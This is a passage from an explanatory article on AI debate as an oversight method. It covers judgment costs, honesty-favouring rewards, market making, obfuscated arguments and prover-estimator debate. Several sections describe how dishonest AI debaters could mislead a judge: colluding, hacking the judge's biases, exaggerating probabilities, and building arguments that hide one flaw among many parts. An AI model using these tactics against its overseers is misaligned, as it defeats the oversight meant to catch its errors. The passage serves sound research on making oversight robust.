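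Even with *K* = 1, the constant is enormous. When the opponent disputes a probability, the judge collects 192*d*² log 100 answers to that one question, with *d* = 150*K* rounded up. These numbers are in the protocol as published, in both the 2023 version and the 2024 conference version. The proof uses the natural logarithm, which gives

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million answers.

In the caffeine example, this means asking about 20 million people, or the same people many times over, whether one study is flawed. At a minute per answer, that is about 330,000 hours, or 166 years of full-time work. The judge needs none of these answers if the opponent raises no dispute or if the disputed step involves no human judgment. But a single run guarantees only a 60 percent chance of the right verdict, and the 101 runs needed to reach 98 percent could take up to 2 billion answers.

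The number is so large because the test is strict. With *K* = 1, the raters' share must fall within 1/600 of the defender's stated probability, so a defender who says 75 percent loses if the share is 75.2 percent. A cautious statistical bound accounts for part of the number, but a pollster who wanted the accuracy needed for the proof, within 1/1,200 with 98 percent confidence, would still need about two million answers if opinion were evenly split. A more lenient test would need fewer answers but give a weaker guarantee.

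*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a proof that the protocol is correct, which a computer has checked in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The proof's constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the ones in the proof.

"Constant" therefore means that the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the number of questions in the plan, as long as *K* stays the same. A plan with a trillion questions for people would need no more judgments than one with a thousand. If a plan has fewer than about 20 million questions, having people answer all of them would take fewer judgments than the debate. It would also be more reliable than one run of the debate, because the theorem assumes that the plan gives the right answer more than two-thirds of the time when people answer every question.

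The honest players face the same strict standard. With *K* = 1, an honest defender's stated probability has to be within 1/1,200 (less than a tenth of a percentage point) of the true share of people who would say yes. In the proof, the defender reaches this accuracy by sampling its own predictions of human answers about 80 million times at each step of a million-step computation. A model might be able to state the probability directly, but it would still need to be this accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume the players are too capable, and they ask whether a less accurate model of human judgment would be enough.

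### From bits to minutes

The results above can be compared with the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran with human experts in 2019. The last row of the table assumes five rounds at the maximum length their rules allowed.

| Debate | What the judge reads | Judgments | What each judgment involves | Honest player's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2018 | 4 or 6 pixels | 1 | Which of two digits fits better | 10,000 trial continuations per move |
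| Circuit of a million gates | 23 bits | 1 | The rule for one gate | Working out or checking about a million gates |
| Doubly efficient, people agree | One step and what it depends on | At most 1 | Whatever that step asks | About *T* log *T* |
| Doubly efficient, people differ, *K* = 1 | The same, for each rater | Up to 20 million | The same | About *T* log *T*, with a large multiplier |
| Physics, 2019 | Up to 5,000 characters | 1 | Whether a claim is better with an objection or without it | An expert's time |

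At eight bits per character, 23 bits is less than three characters, while one 250-character argument from the physics debates is 2,000 bits. The comparison is unfair to the human judges, who have to work out what each sentence means, often from other sentences. The judge in the theorem can read any position in the transcript directly, and the meaning of a 0 or a 1 there is fixed in advance.

In the 2023 theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge's reading includes everything the disputed step depends on, so it grows with the length of the question put to a human. If a lawyer can't rule on clause 14 of a 100-page contract without the rest of it, the question includes the whole contract, and the lawyer reads all 100 pages to make one judgment. The protocol saves reading only where the task has steps that make sense with little context.

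The difficulty of the judge's decision varies just as much. In slides about the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show a debate in which one player claims it can reverse the one-way function that Bitcoin relies on. The player gives its method an invented name, and the judge can't assess the mathematics. The opponent replies that the program will either run for more than an hour or fail on at least one of a list of inputs. The first player supplies the program, it doesn't work, and the judge rules for the opponent. Deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw also takes a single judgment, but there is no program to run, and an expert may need several hours to answer carefully.

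Shortening arguments to save reading time may leave the judge spending that time on clarifications instead. Five full rounds of the physics debates come to roughly 800 words, which most people can read in about four minutes, well within the ten-minute target. But the 250-character limit also let players be ambiguous, and the remedy was to quote answers from cross-examination. One question and answer could run to 400 characters, longer than the argument they were meant to clarify. Word limits on critics carry the same risk.

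*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* instead let the judge respond to the debaters between turns. The judge then doesn't have to read background that turns out not to matter and can ask for missing context, but has to notice that it is missing.

A very short debate may also be easier to manipulate. In *debate with self play best of n optimization*, researchers tested a proposer and a critic on coding, puzzle and mathematical proof tasks, with and without a rebuttal. Instead of training the players, they picked the best of several candidate arguments, which takes less compute. Their initial results suggest that deeper debates are more robust to *judge hacking*, in which players win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. A rebuttal may therefore be worth reading when the players have been optimised to win, even if it adds nothing to the verdict when they are honest.

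## Scoring the players so that honesty pays

The rules of a debate turn the judge's verdict into a reward for each player. Most debate protocols use a *zero-sum* reward, in which the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up. Each player then has a reason to expose the other's faults, since overlooking them can't benefit both. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn that players may collude under other rewards. If both earn something whenever both answers look good, each does best by not pointing out the other's mistakes. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* originally argued for a reward that isn't zero-sum, to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever, but according to a later note in the text, it gave little argument for this.

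A zero-sum reward doesn't favour honesty by itself. If the judge likes confident players, players will learn to sound confident. According to Barnes and colleagues, the judge must also prefer honest play to each dishonest strategy more than half the time.

To see why this is enough, suppose both players follow the same rules, so that two players with the same strategy each win half their debates. Suppose also that lies beat an honest opponent 45 percent of the time. A player who lies in a share *d* of its debates then wins

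(1 − *d*) × 50 + *d* × 45 = 50 − 5*d* percent

against an honest opponent. It would win 50 percent by never lying, so it gains by giving up its lies, however few they are.

The condition covers every dishonest strategy, so a single exception violates it. If the judge sees through 99 kinds of lie but falls for the hundredth 55 percent of the time, training will favour the hundredth. A narrow margin is also hard to learn from. If the honest debater wins 51 percent of the time, a developer needs roughly 10,000 debates to distinguish this from an even contest. The target in the physics debates was 90 percent, a much wider margin.

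### Assuming that one player is honest

Barnes and colleagues had the judge in those debates assume that at least one player was completely honest, because finding evidence of a lie can be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments.

*How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) argues that a judge who simply backs the side that seems more likely to be right gives the players poor incentives. Suppose the players are debating the total of a long list of numbers. If one catches the other in a false subtotal, the judge still doesn't know the total, so the player who found the error may get no credit for it. Late in training, a judge might trust whichever player answers first, because that player can usually pick the true answer. The first player then has no need to defend the answer.

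Making a player lose as soon as it says something visibly false doesn't solve this either. A player could refuse to split its total into subtotals, since each one gives the opponent something to attack. In reply, Paul Christiano proposed that if nobody challenges a statement with *N* steps left, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it in a debate of *N* steps. This rewards players for challenging false statements, although he acknowledged that the assumption won't hold early in training.

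Assuming that one player is honest causes a problem when both lie. Barnes and colleagues worry that the judge may reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a player for being less dishonest than its opponent. A model that cut its lies from ten per debate to two might then score no better, so training would not reinforce the change.

One reader of their post thought that catching lies would supply some of the missing reward. Suppose the debate ends at the first lie, one player lies in 10 percent of its statements and the other in 20 percent, and each lie is caught at once. Leaving out rounds in which both lie, the more honest player wins about 69 percent of the time. But this works only if the judge punishes lies on minor points, and a player caught in one will insist that the point is irrelevant.

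Concessions are also less informative than the rule implies. The judge treats a conceded objection as correct, but an honest player might concede a false objection that it thinks it can survive, because it should contest an objection only if that gives it a better chance of winning than conceding does. Its opponent has reason to raise such objections, since a player with a 10 percent chance of winning the debate gains by raising any objection that has a better than 10 percent chance of success. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that their instructions to judges were wrong about concessions.

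### Three kinds of equilibrium

Whether honesty earns more reward than dishonesty can depend on what the other player does. Game theorists distinguish several senses in which a strategy can be best, and each requires something different from training. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

A *dominant strategy* is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. Honesty is dominant in this table because the top row has the higher value in both columns.

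| Player's chance of winning, percent | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Player is honest | 50 | 60 |
| Player lies | 40 | 50 |

Training is easiest here. A model learns that honesty pays even if its practice opponent is weak or dishonest.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. The next table adds a second kind of lie.

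| Player's chance of winning, percent | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies subtly | Opponent lies crudely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is honest | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Player lies subtly | 45 | 50 | 90 |
| Player lies crudely | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Honesty beats both kinds of lie more than half the time, so the only Nash equilibrium has both players honest. But honesty is no longer dominant, because a subtle lie beats a crude liar 90 percent of the time and honesty only 60 percent. A model that practises against crude liars will therefore learn to lie subtly. It learns honesty only once its opponent has improved, so the two have to improve together.

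In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to a move, and a follower sees it and makes its best reply. The leader chooses its move with that reply in mind. Suppose a defender either makes an honest claim or lies, and a critic either objects or accepts. The critic's score is the negative of the defender's.

| Defender's points | Critic objects | Critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Defender is honest | +1 | 0 |
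| Defender lies | −1 | +1 |

If the defender and the critic choose at the same moment, no fixed pair of choices is stable. The critic wants to accept honest claims, but then the defender wants to lie. In the only Nash equilibrium, the defender lies a third of the time and the critic objects a third of the time. If the critic can see whether the claim is a lie, a liar gets −1 and an honest defender gets 0, so the defender is honest.

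This requires a critic that recognises the particular lie. If its only information were how often the defender lies, the defender would do best to keep lying a third of the time. In training, the critic would have to learn a good reply to each new strategy, even one the defender rarely uses, before the defender could benefit from it.

The proofs about debate also differ in this respect. In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest defender of a true claim has a strategy that works against any opponent, while prover-estimator debate is proven to give correct answers at equilibrium. Neither proof shows whether training reaches such behaviour.

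### Scoring stated probabilities

Rewarding players for winning fails when they have to state how likely something is. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest player says 98 percent and the dishonest player says 99.99 percent. When the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98 percent of the time, the dishonest player's figure looks better because it was closer to certainty. A model trained to win as often as possible will therefore exaggerate.

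Their remedy is to train players to maximise an expected score. A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Under the logarithmic rule, a player scores the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Chance | Honest player's score | Dishonest player's score | Honest player's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.98 | ln 0.98 = −0.0202 | ln 0.9999 = −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
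| Claim is false | 0.02 | ln 0.02 = −3.912 | ln 0.0001 = −9.210 | +5.298 |

The honest player's average lead is

0.98 × (−0.0201) + 0.02 × 5.298 = 0.086 nats,

where a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. It falls slightly behind in most debates and more than makes up for this in the rest.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a player gets its highest expected score by stating the probability it believes, and *strictly proper* if every other answer scores less. Suppose a player believes a claim has probability *p* and states *q*. Its expected logarithmic score is

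*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. The rule is therefore strictly proper. It also works in a zero-sum game in which each player receives its own score minus its opponent's. A player can't change what its opponent stated, so it still does best by maximising its own score.

Another proper rule, the *Brier score*, penalises a player by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The honest player would also do better under this rule, but only by (0.9999 − 0.98)², or about 0.0004. The logarithmic rule penalises false certainty much more heavily, and a player that gives 100 percent to a false claim under it loses infinitely many points, which is awkward in training.

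Even under the logarithmic rule, the dishonest player can still be ahead by chance after 100 debates, because there is about a 13 percent probability that the claim was true in all of them. The rule also needs an outcome to score against. If that outcome is the judge's verdict, players have a reason to predict the verdict, so the rule rewards the truth only to the extent that the judge finds it.

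Separate probabilities can also misrepresent what a player knows. Suppose an honest player is sure that *A* and *B* can't both be true but has no idea which is false. If it gives each a 50 percent probability, the judge may conclude that there is a 25 percent chance both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have players condition each answer on earlier ones. The player can then say that *A* has a 50 percent probability and that *B* has zero probability if *A* is true.

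### Rewarding closeness to the judge's final belief

Kovařík and Carey analyse a reward based on how close each player's answer comes to what the judge finally believes. If the players answer *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the judge ends up believing *f̂*, the first player receives

|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|

and the other player receives the negative of this. If the answers are 0.8 and 0.4 and the judge ends at 0.7, the player who said 0.8 gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

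This reward is not a proper scoring rule. If the judge has a 98 percent chance of ending at 1 and otherwise ends at 0, a player that answers 0.98 is off by 0.039 on average, while one that answers 1 is off by only 0.02. The problem doesn't arise in the model that Kovařík and Carey study, because its players know all the facts and can work out where optimal arguments will lead the judge.

In this model, called *feature debate*, an argument reveals one true fact and each player can reveal *N* facts. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them properly, but doesn't account for the players choosing facts that suit them. If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, honesty wins, because either player can reveal all of them without the other's help. If it depends on even one more, the judge's conclusion can be as wrong as possible.

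Kovařík and Carey describe three ways for this to happen:

- **Unfair questions.** Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on. They are, but the judge thinks each is equally likely to be on or off. A player who can show only five leaves the judge at (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, while the opponent shows irrelevant facts. Both players then do best by answering 3 percent, although the truth is 100.
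- **Unstable debates.** If the question is whether the number of switches that are on is odd, the judge stays at 50 percent until it has seen the last switch. If the judge instead expects most switches to be off, each one shown to be on can swing it from near-certainty on one side to near-certainty on the other.
- **Distracting evidence.** A player reveals an unlikely problem, and its opponent must spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. By repeating this, a dishonest player can use up the debate.

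The prospects are better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, as when a buyer weighs the pros and cons of a car. The strengths of such evidence add up on the scale of log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the judge starts at 50 percent, the evidence for a claim has strengths 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the evidence against it has strengths 2 and 1. If each player shows its two strongest points, the judge ends at 5 − 3 = 2, or 88 percent. All the evidence would give 7 − 3 = 4, or 98 percent. The order of speaking makes no difference, and at the only equilibrium both players answer 88 percent.

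The players in this example say nothing false but choose what to show. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* makes the more general point that a correct verdict does not determine which true statements a player presents.

Kovařík and Carey also show that if the outcome depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. A designer can check for this without knowing the answers. By this test, the debates of Carro and colleagues would be a poor basis for rewards, because the second speaker usually had a large advantage. Passing the test doesn't show that a debate favours the truth, since in the example of the ten switches the order makes no difference and the judge is still badly wrong.

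### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) separates the job of predicting the judge's belief from that of changing it. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows.

1. A predictor states the probability that the judge will answer yes at the end.
2. An adversary writes an argument meant to move this prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and states a new probability.
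4. They repeat these steps until the prediction stops moving or they reach a limit.
5. The judge reads the arguments and gives a final probability.

The predictor's reward depends on how accurately it predicted the judge's final belief, and the adversary's reward depends on how far each argument moved that prediction. After training, the developer discards the adversary and uses the predictor. If training has gone well, its prediction matches what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

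The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a trader can change the event's probability from the current price *p* to *p*′. If *p*′ is higher, the trader buys "yes" shares and expects a return of *p*′/*p* − 1. If it is lower, the trader buys "no" shares and expects (1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*) − 1. For example, raising the probability from 50 to 80 percent gives an expected return of 60 percent. If the price holds steady while such traders are in the market, it should already reflect everything they could do to change it. Here the event is the judge's answer, and the traders' actions are arguments. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a version closer to a real market, in which models buy and sell claims at posted prices.

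The adversary must care only about its current argument. Suppose an honest argument would move the prediction from 50 to 90 percent, a gain of 40 points. An adversary that plans ahead might first use a misleading argument to move it to 20 percent, then refute that argument to move it to 90, for a total of 100 points. Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage because he expects that checking that a model isn't planning several steps ahead will be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

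He also argues that the predictor should account for all potentially convincing arguments, while a debate covers only those for the two competing answers. But a belief that no argument can change may still be false. And if the adversary can find something that would change the judge's mind about every answer, the prediction may never settle.

A reader raised the further problem that the judge in market making must reach the right conclusion from the arguments, while the judge in a debate only has to decide which argument is better. In the earlier example of 1,024 numbers, a debate needed only ten additions because an opponent could challenge a false subtotal. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's subtotals, so the adversary would have to show every addition.

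Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's answers for the two halves of the list. If the predictor is already right about shorter lists, this exposes any mistake about a longer one. The reader objected that outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is simpler, so wrong answers could support each other in a circle. For instance, the predictor's answers 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2 could each be used to support the other.

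### Measuring the incentive directly

To measure whether a reward favours honesty, a designer can use the comparison of truthful and untruthful play that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed, which they call the *agent score difference*. Let *p*_T be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a player has argued for it, and *p*_F the probability it gives to the false answer after a player has argued for that. These come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. The researchers used Brier scores for their main results because logarithms can become infinite. Their formula then simplifies to

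score difference = 2(*p*_T − *p*_F).

A value of 2 means the judge always believes the truth and never the lie. At zero, a player gains nothing by being truthful, and below zero it does better by lying.

The test used 100 grade-school mathematics problems, each paired with a plausible wrong answer. The players were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The middle column of figures below is half the score difference, in percentage points.

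| Protocol | Score difference | Judge's extra belief in a truthful player | Judge's expected score (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 | −0.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 | −0.63 to −0.55 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 | −0.16 to −0.14 |

Debate gave the strongest incentive, but its advantage over having a judge hear no arguments was only about seven to nine percentage points. The judge who heard no arguments already put about 81 percent probability on the correct answer, which left limited room for improvement. The number of turns, and whether the players spoke at the same time, made no significant difference. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that being able to ask questions made the consultancy judge easier to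 manipulate.

To estimate how a player would respond to these incentives, they assume that it chooses the truth with probability

*e*^(*D*/*β*) / (1 + *e*^(*D*/*β*)),

where *D* is the score difference and *β* sets how weakly the player responds to rewards. With *β* = 1, as in their results, a difference of 1.4 makes the player truthful about 80 percent of the time, while 0.33 makes it truthful only 58 percent of the time.

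A judge can look accurate without giving consultants an incentive to be honest. The gullible AI judge that Michael described believed consultants equally often whatever they said, so the score difference is zero, no matter how accurate the judge looks when a knowledgeable consultant chooses its own answer.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also object to using accuracy to compare debate with assigned consultancy. Their own formula weakens that objection. When a coin toss assigns the sides, the average probability that the judge gives to the correct answer is

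½*p*_T + ½(1 − *p*_F) = ½ + ½(*p*_T − *p*_F),

which rises and falls with the score difference. The same holds for simultaneous debate between identical players, so both measures rank the two protocols the same way. Accuracy is most misleading when players choose their own answers.

The players in this test lied because a prompt told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive might lie better. An average can also hide questions on which lying scores higher than honesty. If honesty scores 1.5 higher on 95 questions and lying scores 1 higher on the other five, the average still favours honesty by 1.375, but a player that can recognise those five will still lie on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore recommend that future tests also report the worst cases.

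## Dealing with arguments whose flaw no player can find

A reward for exposing lies works only if the honest player can find them. In the debate about the total of 1,024 numbers, the opponent could find the false subtotal by adding up half the list. By contrast, an *obfuscated argument* is an argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither player can find with feasible effort. Even if both players know that the conclusion is false, the honest one can't tell the judge which step is wrong.

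Irving and others pointed out that good play might sometimes take too much computation. Years later, in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that this was also a practical problem, because a dishonest player could often use ordinary language to build arguments whose flaw no player could find. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

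### Building an argument around a hidden error

The dishonest player doesn't need to know where the flaw is. It picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then asserts the subclaim, argues that the subclaim supports its answer, and defends both claims in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. Let *F* be the false claim, and let *A* be a statement that has a 50 percent chance of being true as far as either player knows. The dishonest player makes two claims:

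1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together the two claims imply *F*, so one of them must be false. If *A* is true, the false one is claim 2, and if *A* is false, it is claim 1. To defend claim 1, the player picks another uncertain statement, *B*, and claims that *B* implies *A* and that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. The player defends claim 2 in the same way with a third statement, *C*. The argument now has four parts, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds it has 1,024 parts, still with a single error, and an opponent who picks a part at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

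The physics arguments, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, looked more natural. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake, and checking every claim seemed to be the easiest way to find it. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### What the judge sees

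RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number too large to factor by any known practical method, but a quick test can show that it isn't prime. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest player claims that the number has a factor, because a primality test shows that it does, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest player claims that there is no factor below some number *X* and none above it, choosing *X* so that a factor is equally likely to be in either range. The honest player knows that one of the dishonest player's two claims is false but can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range.

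The dishonest player can likewise claim that some step in the honest player's proof must be wrong but that it doesn't know which. Whichever argument the judge follows to the end, one player says the last statement is correct and the other says it has a small chance of being wrong. The statement the judge checks is always correct if the argument is honest and almost always correct if it is dishonest.

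Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest player might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If the proof had a mistake, the dishonest player should be able to find it, so its failure is evidence that the proof is sound. The honest player's failure to find a factor is no such evidence, because nobody would expect it to succeed.

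This defence is harder to use in the physics debates. The honest player could object that the opponent's argument is suspiciously long or that nobody would reason that way, but honest arguments can also be long and unnatural, because experts have to replace their shortcuts with steps a layperson can follow. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the players' largest disagreement about a final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest player, which is probably too much to ask.

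One reader suggested that the honest player should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano replied that the honest player's reasons for calling it obfuscated may come from experience with similar problems and be hard to justify to the judge.

They concluded that when players have limited computing power, a debate can support trust only in conclusions that those players could verify themselves. The argument must either be small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws, so random checks will find one. If the players have the resources to check every step, they could instead write out the whole argument and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check it. Amplification has the same weakness, since a decomposition can include questions that the model doesn't know how to answer.

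### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in June 2025 so that a player could win against an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. Their current version works as follows.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely the claim is to be true. The prover receives a small payment that depends on how far the estimator agrees with it.
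2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the probabilities of their being true or false together.
4. The system draws a true-or-false answer for every subclaim from these probabilities and combines the answers with the aggregator. It compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. The prover gains if the difference is in the direction it named and loses if it is in the other direction.
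5. The prover chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the players return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stake grows each round. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90 percent probability and the prover says this is too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60 percent, the prover gains 0.3 times the round's stake on average. If they imply 90 percent, the prover gains nothing on average. The estimator therefore can't support a claim in one round and doubt everything that supports it in the next without risking a loss.

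To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose a dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 has no factors. The prover divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator has run the primality test, which shows that one range does, but all ten seem equally likely. The estimator therefore gives the main claim a probability of zero and each range a 90 percent chance of containing no factor.

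The prover picks a range, says that 90 percent is too low and splits the range into ten smaller ones. The estimator gives each of these a 99 percent chance of being clear, and gives each range in the next round 99.9 percent. Suppose the judge can check a range at that point. The prover gains 0.001 if the range is clear, which has probability 0.999, and loses 0.999 if it contains the factor, which has probability 0.001. The prover's average gain is zero, and to do better it would need to know something about where the factor is.

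### Stability

An estimator can use the same probabilities against a true argument. Suppose an honest prover defends a proof of 1,000 steps. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step 99.9 percent, as if exactly one unknown step were wrong. These numbers are consistent, so the prover can't expose a contradiction. When the judge finds that the chosen step is correct, the prover gains only 0.001. Distinguishing this from the dishonest prover's average of zero would take a great many debates.

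Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise a win to an honest prover only if it has a *stable decomposition*, whose conclusion does not change when a few subclaims are judged wrongly. Let *z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, *z*′ a set of answers that may contain errors, and *M* the aggregator. The decomposition is *ρ-stable* if, for every *ε* above zero,

P[*z*′ᵢ ≠ *z*ᵢ] ≤ *ε* for every subclaim *i* implies P[*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ *ρε*.

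In words, if each answer has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* percent chance of changing. This must hold however the errors are correlated.

For the proof of 1,000 steps, *ρ* is 1,000. If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong and exactly one step is wrong every time, the proof always fails. A vote is much more stable. In the earlier example of a claim that needs the support of most of 99 papers, suppose 66 papers support it. At least 17 of them would have to be flawed to change the majority. If each has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the average number of flawed papers is 0.66, so 17 or more are flawed at most 3.9 percent of the time (0.66/17). Here *ρ* is about 4.

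Stability prevents an estimator from splitting a large error into tiny errors across many subclaims. If it is far wrong about the main claim, it must either contradict itself or be noticeably wrong about at least one subclaim, which the prover can choose. Because the stakes grow, the prover wins more when the estimator finally becomes accurate again than it lost earlier.

The 2025 version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found and corrected the error. The definition above is the corrected one.

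The protocol does not need stability to defeat a false argument. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the estimator can defeat those too, so the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safer than accepting a false claim, but it leaves people without an answer that the prover knows.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the decomposition has *ρ* = 4 and a depth of three rounds. An honest prover can expect to gain at least 1/4⁴, or 1/256, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. A prover that answers a share *p* of questions correctly can expect no more than *p*/256, plus a small error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. Lying on one question in ten therefore lowers the prover's expected gain by about 1/2,560 per debate, which is a weak signal to learn from.

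The guarantee holds only on average over questions because the estimator doesn't have to know the truth about any particular one. It needs probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth across the whole set of questions. To prove that such an estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with uniform probabilities and adjust them to remove any difference the prover can detect between them and the true answers. They show that a limited number of adjustments is enough.

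The adjustments depend on the prover, so the prover's strategy has to be fixed first. The result is therefore about a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times per prover update during training, so that the prover always learns against an opponent that has adapted to it.

Nobody can carry out the construction, because every adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training will find it. The size limit grows in proportion to 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10^89 for 99. Arguments are often stable because they rely on many pieces of evidence, so the arguments that best meet the stability condition can be the ones with the largest size limit for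 the estimator.

The players must also have similar knowledge. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the players should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't counter.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they believe is the first attempt to train language models with this protocol. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, and larger models stood in for the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were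 close to 50 percent.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn. Their evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too weak to break down a claim or judge its parts. They acknowledge that the small models and shallow debates probably contributed, and that the results don't refute the theory. They did not test obfuscated arguments.

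### Sampling a subclaim instead of finding the flaw

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

1. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. The aggregator must turn these answers into the defender's answer to the main claim.
2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the defender loses at once.
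3. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The defender must now defend its answer to that subclaim.
4. When they reach an agreed depth, the judge rules on the last subclaim, and the defender wins if its answer matches.

Suppose the defender says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers are lies, so a random pick from the 66 is a lie with probability at least 17/66, or slightly more than 1/4.

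Now suppose the defender says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single error would reverse the result, so checking one of the 50 at random might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to error, and the defender loses even if all 50 papers do support the claim. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people make mistakes when judging and should distrust an argument that one mistake would overturn.

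The measure behind step 2 is *fractional block sensitivity*. A "block" is a set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. To calculate the sensitivity, give each subclaim a weight of zero or more so that every block has a total weight of at least 1, and make the sum of all the weights as small as possible. With *t*ᵢ as the weight of subclaim *i*, the sensitivity is

min Σ *t*ᵢ, subject to Σ *t*ᵢ over *i* in *B* ≥ 1 for every block *B*.

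When the defender counts 66 of the 99 papers as support, every block includes at least 17 of those 66, so a weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 is enough. The total is then 66/17, or about 3.9. When the defender counts 50, each of the 50 papers is a block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

The opponent picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the defender answers the main claim wrongly, its wrong answers to the subclaims form a block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. The weights of those subclaims add up to at least 1, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the total weight of all the subclaims. This calculation works for any aggregator. The sensitivity also equals the smallest *ρ* for which the decomposition is *ρ*-stable, so the two protocols handle the same arguments.

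### How many runs a lie survives

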